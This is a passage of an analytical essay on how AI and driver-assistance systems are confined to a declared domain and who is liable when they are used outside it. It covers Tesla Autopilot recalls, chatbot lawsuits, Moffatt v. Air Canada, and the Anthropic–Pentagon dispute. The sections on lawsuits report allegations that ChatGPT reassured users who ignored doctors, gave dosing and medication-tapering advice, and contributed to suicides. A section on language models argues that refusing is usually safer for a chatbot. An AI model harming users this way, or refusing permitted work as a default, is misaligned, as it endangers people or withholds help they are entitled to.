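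NHTSA declined to develop the verification method, calling the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical" and unlikely to change the available technology (NHTSA, 2020). It argued that a domain has many dimensions, including weather, lighting and traffic, that systems differ widely, and that makers alter them through software updates. US vehicle standards must also be objective and practicable, and if a system runs only on mapped roads, its other limits could not be tested safely on a track. Above all, a Level 2 system relies on an attentive driver to manage the conditions.

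These objections are strong against a single test for every system and condition, but much weaker against a test for road type. An inspector could take a car to 20 ordinary streets and see whether a motorway-only system switches on. The technology already existed, since Tesla's cars used satellite positions and road data to identify the type of road they were on.

### The Autopilot investigation and the recall

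In the same 2020 letter, NHTSA wrote that it had not found that Autopilot warranted a defect investigation. It opened one in August 2021, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022).

The investigators reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) sorts them as follows.

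| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| Lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| Driver apparently turned off the steering by accident | 111 | 0 |
| Involved a test version of Full Self-Driving | 75 | 1 |
| Excluded: another vehicle at fault, Autopilot not relevant, or unclear | 377 | 15 |
| Other | 37 | 0 |

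The investigators set aside 39% of the alleged Autopilot crashes, including about half of the fatal ones. But the frontal crashes were strong evidence that drivers had not been watching the road. For 109 of them, the investigators could tell from the data how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 cases, and for at least ten seconds in 19 of those. A car at 70 mph travels more than 150 metres in five seconds.

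Many of these drivers had satisfied the car's check on their attention. The NTSB had warned in 2017 that pressure on the steering wheel was a poor measure of attention, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. NHTSA found that Tesla was an "industry outlier" in combining a weak check on the driver with a system that would run in many conditions. Turning the wheel also switched off Autopilot's steering, which could discourage drivers from staying involved in the driving, while other makers' systems paused the assistance and then resumed it automatically. NHTSA also said the name "Autopilot" could lead drivers to trust the system too much.

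The review could not establish whether cars using Autopilot crashed more often per mile than other cars. Tesla received automatic reports of few crashes other than those that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. The finding of a defect was based instead on a pattern of crashes that attentive drivers would have avoided.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, acknowledging that Autopilot's controls might be "insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update that still let drivers use automatic steering outside controlled-access highways. According to the text quoted by Teslarati, the update added checks on drivers who did so and suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

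NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, describing a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. The agency had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. On the same day, it opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes under that inquiry and cites Tesla's statement that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. By January 2026, nearly 99% of the cars had received the software update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), but that figure doesn't measure whether drivers pay more attention.

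### *Benavides v. Tesla*

In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee responsible for the rest. The award against Tesla was $19.5 million to Benavides's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). In February 2026 the judge refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

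Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's negligence, not the car's design, caused the crash, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*. Tesla has also said that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and other business groups told the appeals court in July that the verdict would impose a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. Florida, joined by Alabama and Georgia, also asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That cut would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The appeal was still pending in August.

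Tesla generally argues that the manual and the screen warned drivers, who remained responsible. The argument has force in McGee's case, since drivers know without a manual that they should look at the road. The jury evidently agreed in part, because it gave him two-thirds of the blame.

The reply is that the misuse was foreseeable and preventable. By 2019 the NTSB had told Tesla that drivers were using Autopilot on unsuitable roads and paying too little attention. NHTSA had advised manufacturers in 2016 to account for foreseeable misuse. People are also bad at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, so many drivers cannot stay as attentive as the warnings require. Blocking Autopilot on roads with intersections would not have made McGee attentive, but it would have given him less reason to think he could look away.

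### When the car cannot see that it cannot see

Road type is an easy limit to enforce because a map doesn't depend on the view from the car, but visibility is harder. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that also requires supervision, relies entirely on cameras to detect the road ahead. It is supposed to recognise when glare, dust or fog has degraded their view and warn the driver.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine incidents, one of them fatal, in which Tesla's system for detecting reduced visibility may have failed. In the crashes the agency reviewed, FSD either did not detect the reduced visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has been developing an improved detector that, by its own analysis, might have affected three of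 the nine incidents. In March NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million cars, the step that usually precedes a recall, according to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*.

Nine incidents among so many cars are weak evidence of how often the warning fails, and NHTSA suspects under-reporting. The warning relies on the cameras to detect that fog has impaired those same cameras. This weakness is similar to that of a language model judging its own confidence. A separate sensor or a local weather report would provide an independent check.

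Some drivers also still fail to pay attention. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla driver says he was asleep on FSD* that in October a driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on when his car hit a patrol car at a crash scene, seriously injuring two officers. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) found three more fatal crashes in federal filings, though redactions limit what the public can learn from the filings. A report that a system was engaged does not establish that it caused the crash.

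### Robotaxis inside a mapped area

A robotaxi has no driver to decide where the system is suitable, so the operator must decide. Waymo's cars accept trips only within mapped service areas. Tesla began a commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September with its Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Tesla's argument that the driver determines the operating environment cannot apply to this car.

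An enforced domain also makes safety easier to measure. In 2025 Waymo reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 85% fewer crashes involving suspected serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The company's own researchers made the comparison, and it doesn't cover places the cars do not go. But Waymo knows where every mile took place and can choose a human benchmark to match. A fair benchmark is much harder to construct for Autopilot, which drivers could use on almost any road with lane markings.

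Keeping a car inside a mapped area does not ensure that it can handle everything there. School bus and school zone rules, for example, depend on what is happening on a mapped street at the time. Waymo's cars broke school bus rules, and CBT News reported in November that NHTSA is examining the company's software fix in 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had completed it. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in such zones. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

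### How much of this applies to language models?

A car can measure its position and speed directly, without relying on the software that drives it. A chatbot usually has to infer the topic of a request, who sent it and what is at stake. "How much paracetamol is dangerous?" might come from a nurse, a novelist or someone in crisis. No sensor can tell them apart, and a filter strict enough to block the person in crisis would also block the nurse and the novelist. This is one reason scope limits on language models work less reliably than limits drawn on a map.

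However, some conditions of a text request, such as a document's length or a patient's recorded age, are as easy to check as a car's position. A company can also require a hospital login and control what the model is connected to. An assistant for booking interviews cannot rank applicants by their CVs if it has no access to the CVs and users cannot upload or paste them. Like the seat belt rule, these measures work even if the model misunderstands the request.

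Refusing is also usually safer for a chatbot than for a car. If a driver ignored every warning, the 2016 version of Autopilot would stop the car in its lane, which is dangerous on a motorway. A chatbot can pass an uncertain request to a member of staff, and outside an emergency the main drawback is delay.

The lesson about supervision applies most directly to AI products. Many, including TORTUS's medical note-taker, depend on a professional to review each draft. A click on "approve" is as weak a sign of attention as a hand on the steering wheel. If a doctor approves a two-page letter after three seconds, the company can be fairly sure the doctor didn't read it. To measure attention directly, the company could also plant known errors in practice drafts and count how many its users catch.

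## Who is accountable when a model is used outside its declared domain?

A jury divided the blame for the Key Largo Autopilot crash between Tesla and the driver. Chatbot cases can involve more parties, such as the company that develops the model, another that builds a product on it, a professional who relies on its answers, and a patient or customer who acts on them. If the use was outside the declared domain, each can argue that somebody else should have prevented it.

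### The defence that the user broke the terms

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025) accuses OpenAI of designing a defective product and failing to warn of its dangers, among other claims.

OpenAI responded in a November 2025 filing that a teenager's misuse of ChatGPT had contributed to his death. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's misuse of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's point that its terms of use require users to follow its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for "suicide" or "self-harm". OpenAI also cited its published advice to check answers independently, according to Dataconomy.

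The company's best argument is that it cannot supervise every conversation. It can set a clear rule and train the model to direct people in danger towards help. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had directed Raine to help more than 100 times, and that he had suicidal thoughts before he started using it. If a company has taken reasonable precautions and a user gets around them, it seems unfair to hold the company responsible for everything that follows.

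But a rule against self-harm is an odd one to enforce by contract, because it is meant to protect the same person who breaks it, and that person may be in no state to be deterred by terms of use. The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025). Like the road limit in Autopilot's manual, the rule could restrict use only if the product enforced it. The advice to check answers is even less relevant, since the parents' main complaint is not that ChatGPT got its facts wrong.

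The case is still open. In February 2026 the Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) grouped it with similar suits and paused legal challenges to the complaints. The group then had twelve cases, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). By July it had about two dozen, and the families' lawyers expected 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

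Terms of use can be a stronger defence in privacy suits than in suits over dangerous defects. In one privacy suit, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had agreed to terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). Consent could well settle what a company was allowed to do with someone's data, but it is much harder to argue that a user consents to a dangerous defect by clicking "accept".

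### Does foreseeable misuse excuse a defect?

In California, a user who breaks a maker's rules can still win a product-liability claim, because the maker must design for uses it can reasonably foresee as well as those it intends. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and it should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Otherwise, the user's fault reduces the award. If a jury set damages at $1 million and found the user of a model 30% responsible, the developer's share would be $700,000.

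A usage policy can weaken the developer's position. A company that prohibits using its chatbot for self-harm shows that it expects some people to try, so it can hardly claim the use was unforeseeable. But a court would probably consider such use of a very popular chatbot foreseeable even without the prohibition, and a policy backed by working safeguards can help show that the developer took care.

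A more basic question is whether a chatbot is a product. Product liability traditionally covers tangible goods and not services, and SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* says courts now face a choice about whether to extend it to social media features. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users. That verdict helps people who sue chatbot developers for negligence, but it does not settle whether a chatbot is a product, because service providers can be negligent too.

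In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida went further, letting most claims proceed in a mother's suit against Character.AI and Google over her teenage son's suicide (Bloomberg Law, *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide*, 2025). She found that the companies had not shown, at that early stage, that free-speech protections barred the suit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in its conversations. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle suits of this kind, so an appeals court is unlikely to review her reasoning in that case.

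Her distinction works well for some features: a missing age check is part of the design, and an opinion about a novel is an idea. But a language model's design also shapes what it expresses. Telling one patient to ignore a doctor could be a single bad answer, but if a chatbot reliably reassures anyone who wants to ignore a doctor, the developer's training has probably produced that behavior, and a court could reasonably treat it as a design defect. Repeating the conversation a few hundred times would help distinguish these cases.

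### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU has settled part of this question by law. Its Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while older products remain under rules from 1985. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

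A court judges whether a product was defective by the safety people are entitled to expect, taking into account the instructions and any reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, foreseeable use includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behaviour of children. A maker cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. A developer could therefore cite its terms of use as evidence of what users should have expected, and argue that the user was partly at fault, but the terms could not bar the claim.

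The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial loss. Someone who lost money because a chatbot misstated a tax deadline would need another legal basis for a claim.

The preamble also states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered a newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and was injured. The court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

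A developer could argue that a chatbot's wrong dose is also just information. The injured user could reply that the column was a fixed text, whereas a chatbot is software that produces advice for a particular person and is defective if that advice is dangerous. The user's argument seems better, since a product-liability law for software would achieve little if makers could avoid it whenever the harm came through words on a screen. But courts have not yet decided how far the exclusion reaches.

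### What did the developer know about the user?

What the developer knew, and when, can matter a great deal in a negligence claim. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI while the California state cases went ahead. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* explains that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about, and that this knowledge may differ between self-harm and harm to others. A company might know that its chatbot can deepen a user's despair without knowing that it can encourage violence.

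A developer that hosts its own model can learn about individual users by enforcing its usage policy. Families of victims of the school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, say OpenAI had learned about the shooter this way. According to one suit, the company had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not alert the authorities (Michigan Public, 2026).

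OpenAI is in a better position in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

There is a good argument against making developers report every flagged user to the police. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning an attack. An automatic filter catches 90 of them, and also flags one in every 10,000 innocent users. The police would receive about 10,090 names, and fewer than 1% would belong to people planning an attack. Many of the others would be novelists or worried relatives, who might stop asking for help if they knew the company would report them. The argument is weaker once an employee has read a user's conversations and found a specific plan.

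In a third case, an anonymous woman says her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her, and the dispute is partly about when OpenAI found out. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. Her complaint says the company had earlier deactivated his account and then restored it. It also says she had sent a notice of abuse, which the company acknowledged was "extremely serious and troubling", but that it did not restrict the account, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. If she is right on either point, OpenAI had reason to act before April.

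Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports that a judge temporarily ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked and hand over his chat logs. The order shows that a court can make a developer enforce a limit against a known user. It also makes it harder for a developer to claim that it can't control how people use its model once it has published its terms.

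If developers were liable only for dangerous uses they knew about, they would have a reason not to monitor conversations, because what they learned could get them sued for not acting. Courts can reduce this problem by also considering what a reasonably careful company would have known.

### The company that deploys the model

In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for people travelling after a relative's death. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. But the airline did not allow claims after travel and refused to pay.

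British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal heard the case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. The airline argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It also argued that the chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was more accurate than another. Air Canada had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees.

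The ruling came from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but its main point is hard to dispute. A later California law, in effect since January 2026, goes further. It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Moffatt v. Air Canada concerned an overclaim more than off-label use, because Moffatt's question was within the chatbot's purpose. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, which requires that the customer reasonably relied on the answer. A passenger who asked the same chatbot whether it was safe to fly a week after heart surgery would have a weaker claim, because it is less reasonable to rely on an airline's booking assistant for medical advice. The airline would still have a problem if the chatbot had answered with complete confidence. A short refusal would have protected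 both the passenger and the airline, so companies have a legal reason to keep their chatbots within their declared purpose.

Contracts often prevent a deployer from making the model's developer pay, even though the developer knows the model best and may have changed it without notice. AI vendors commonly don't promise accurate answers, require the customer to check outputs, and limit their own liability to a year's fees. If a hospital pays a vendor $100,000 a year under such a contract, and a patient harmed by the product wins $3 million from the hospital, the hospital could recover at most $100,000 from the vendor. Many contracts also make the customer cover the vendor's losses if the customer breaks the usage policy, so a deployer that uses a model outside its declared domain may have to pay the vendor's legal bills as well as its own.

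These terms can be fair. A developer that charges a fraction of a cent per answer cannot insure every decision customers base on those answers, and customers know much more than the developer does about how they will use them. The terms are harder to justify when the developer knew about a weakness and left it out of the documentation. A large hospital may be able to negotiate an exception for undisclosed defects, but a small clinic usually has to accept the standard contract.

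A contract between the provider and the deployer only divides the cost between them. A harmed patient did not sign it and can generally still sue either company. In the EU, a deployer that substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer. Similarly, under the AI Act, a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties.

### The professional who relies on the output

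When a doctor uses a product off-label and the patient is harmed, a malpractice claim usually depends on whether the doctor acted as a reasonably careful colleague would have. Off-label use is not negligent in itself, but the label can be evidence, particularly if it warned of the failure that occurred.

In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Price, Gerke and Cohen examined when doctors advised by an AI program could be liable for harm to a patient. A doctor who gives standard care is generally not liable, even if the program recommended a different treatment that would have worked better. A doctor who follows the program's advice to depart from standard care may be liable if the advice turns out to be wrong. Doctors therefore have a legal incentive to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. The incentive is probably stronger when the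 program is used outside its declared domain, because the doctor would have to defend both the unusual treatment and the decision to trust the program.

Doctors can reasonably object that they control little of this. A hospital may send every X-ray to a program automatically, and a doctor who sees only the result may not know the program's age limit. The American Medical Association (AMA) argued in an issue brief that physicians should not have to be the safeguard against patient harm from clinical AI when they control so little of its development and use. The AMA assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy the tools, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026).

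Under that principle, the maker of the adult X-ray program would be accountable for concealing a weakness on infants, the hospital for sending infants' images to it, and the doctor for trusting a reading she knew to be off-label. The AMA represents doctors and has an interest in spreading liability, but this division is still sensible because it holds each party responsible for what it could have known and changed.

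Provider groups asked the FDA in October to hold developers responsible, Vaidya reported. Their case is convincing for performance within the label, but less so off-label, where the hospital may be the only party that knows the program is reading infants' X-rays. A change in FDA rules also might not protect a doctor or hospital from a malpractice suit, since state law mostly governs those.

### The user who followed the advice

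In October 2026, CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reported on a suit by David Rosenthal, a Washington man. He alleges that he was hospitalised with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. He says it helped him choose medications, gave him dosage instructions and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He accuses OpenAI of breaking California law by advising him on treatment.

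OpenAI could reply that Rosenthal chose not to follow a better source, his doctor, and that the company tells users to check important answers. Rosenthal will have to prove that the advice, and not his existing illness, put him in hospital. A developer could also argue that he broke its rules by asking, but that would depend on the wording in force at the time. OpenAI's current policy restricts people who build or offer tools that give medical advice to others, and a patient who asks about his own treatment does not clearly break it.

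Rosenthal's best argument is probably that ChatGPT reassured a particular user that he was right to ignore his doctor, which a reference book listing a drug's doses cannot do. If it did, it helped remove the main safeguard that OpenAI's own policy relies on, a licensed professional.

Other plaintiffs make related claims. One suit concerns a woman with epilepsy who died after ChatGPT allegedly designed a schedule for reducing the medication keeping her alive (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). In another, a pastor says that ChatGPT's advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay care until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs (Law360, *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*). In a third, over a 19-year-old student's accidental overdose, the parents call ChatGPT an unlicensed medical adviser and "drug coach" (Daily Journal,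 *Parents sue OpenAI, claim ChatGPT encouraged drug use*, 2026). These are all allegations, and most of the conversations are not public.

If the claim is that the advice was unlicensed, the court has to decide whether the company was allowed to give it, and the advice would be a breach even if every dose were correct. States wrote their licensing laws for people, and it is unclear how they apply to a company whose software answers questions. If courts accepted the argument in full, it could cover a great deal of accurate and useful health information. A claim that the advice was defective would target the harm more precisely, although the user would have to prove the defect.

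A developer's public claims also affect how much blame a user deserves. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it made unfounded claims of safety and falsely presented ChatGPT as generally "trustworthy and reliable". The harms they cite include dangerous medical advice. California's attorney general sued the following month over allegedly deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News (*California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). If the states prove that OpenAI encouraged people to trust ChatGPT, the company will find it harder to blame users for doing so.

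### When the customer rejects the developer's limits

In most of these disputes, the developer cites its limits on use after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began before anything had gone wrong, when the Pentagon refused to accept Anthropic's limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

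Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two limits in a public statement in February 2026. On weapons, he argued that the leading AI systems were not yet reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. The weapons objection is mainly about reliability, while the surveillance objection would apply even if Claude worked perfectly and would become stronger as Claude improved.

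The Pentagon replied that it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. It said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which it called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. It also said it would not let a company dictate how it made operational decisions. After the talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a status that restricts the use of a company's products in defence work.

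The government's best argument is that elected officials and military commanders should have control because, unlike a software company, they answer to the public for the use of force. A commander also needs to know that a tool will work in an emergency, without a dispute about whether the contract allows the use. Anthropic's best argument is that a maker knows its product's weaknesses and should not have to sell it for a task it considers unsafe. A government that disagrees can buy from someone else, but the designation also discouraged other companies from using Claude in their defence work.

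In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month in "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case". The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

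The courts did not have to decide whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons to answer either legal question. Tests could at least inform that dispute, though they could not settle the one about surveillance. If the two sides agreed that a system must misidentify a civilian less than once in 10,000 decisions, they would need about 30,000 realistic and independent trials without a mistake under the 3/n rule. Even that result would be hard to trust against an enemy trying to deceive the system.

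The dispute also affects who would be accountable for a later accident. If the military used a model for something its developer had described in writing as unsafe, the military could not claim ignorance. US law protects some defence contractors from liability for design defects if the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. A clear warning about what a model cannot reliably do may therefore protect the developer even when the customer rejects the warning.

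### When anyone can download the model

Anthropic could refuse to supply the Pentagon, and OpenAI could suspend the alleged stalker's account, because both companies either run their models on computers they control or supply them under contract. A developer that releases a model's weights gives up most of this control. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the model privately and remove its safeguards by training it further, and the developer cannot see that person's prompts or withdraw their copy.

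The licence is then the developer's only control over use. To enforce it, the developer has to discover the breach, identify the person responsible and sue them, perhaps in another country. It may also struggle to prove a loss, since a prohibited use usually harms other people more than the developer. The developer can enforce a restriction this way only if the licence contains it, and Qwen's licences, for example, do not refer to Alibaba's usage policy.

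Responsibility therefore tends to shift to whoever deploys the model. The EU's directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for defects the software causes. This is fair if the company chose the model and could have tested it. However, a third party harmed by a user running the model alone has little protection, because the user may have no money and the developer may be exempt or impossible to sue.

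### One harm traced through five parties

Suppose a hospital's website offers an assistant that tells people how urgently they need care. The assistant's maker built it on another company's language model and intends it for adults. One night a father tells the assistant that his six-week-old daughter has a temperature of 38.5°C. At that age a fever needs urgent medical assessment, but the assistant recommends fluids and rest. A nurse approves the message, the father waits until morning, and the baby suffers lasting damage that earlier treatment would have prevented.

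The wrong advice and the injury are the same in every row of this table. Only the background changes.

| Background | Who knew of the limit | Who could most easily have prevented the use | Who probably bears most responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| The maker's tests showed failures on babies, but its instructions gave no age limit | The maker | The maker | The maker |
| The instructions excluded children, but the hospital put the assistant on its children's page | The maker and the hospital | The hospital | The hospital |
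| The nurse saw the baby's age, knew the limit and approved the message anyway | The maker, the hospital and the nurse | The nurse | The nurse, and the hospital as her employer |
| The assistant refused to advise on a baby, so the father entered an adult's age | Everyone, including the father | The father, or a maker that noticed the changed age | Shared between the father and possibly the maker |
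| The model's developer changed the model without notice, and the assistant stopped asking for ages | The maker and the hospital knew the age limit, but nobody had noticed the change | The developer by giving notice, or the maker by retesting | Shared between the developer and the maker |

The answer in the second row could change if the maker's sales staff had helped the hospital set up the children's page, because the maker would then have known of the off-label use and encouraged it. In the third row, the nurse's share of the accountability would shrink if the hospital expected her to approve 200 messages an hour. A court would then have reason to ask whether the hospital had given her a real chance to catch the mistake.

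The fourth row is closest to the defence in *Raine*, because the father broke a clear rule. But a frightened parent at night might well try again with a different age, and the conversation would still mention a baby. If the maker could easily have detected this mismatch, the misuse was both foreseeable and preventable. The father's fault would also be a poor reason to deny his daughter compensation, because she never agreed to any terms.

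The contracts might then move the cost again. A court could order the hospital to pay, but the hospital's contract with the maker might cap what it can recover at a year's fees. The maker might have a similar cap in its contract with the model's developer. The company best placed to prevent the harm could therefore pay very little of the cost.

In the first three rows, a required date of birth and a fixed rule that sends every child's case to a nurse helpline would have stopped the assistant from giving the advice. They would also have worked in the fifth, because changing the language model would not affect a rule outside it. The father could still have entered a false date. A maker that relied on a sentence in the instructions would have to explain to the court why it had not added such a simple check.
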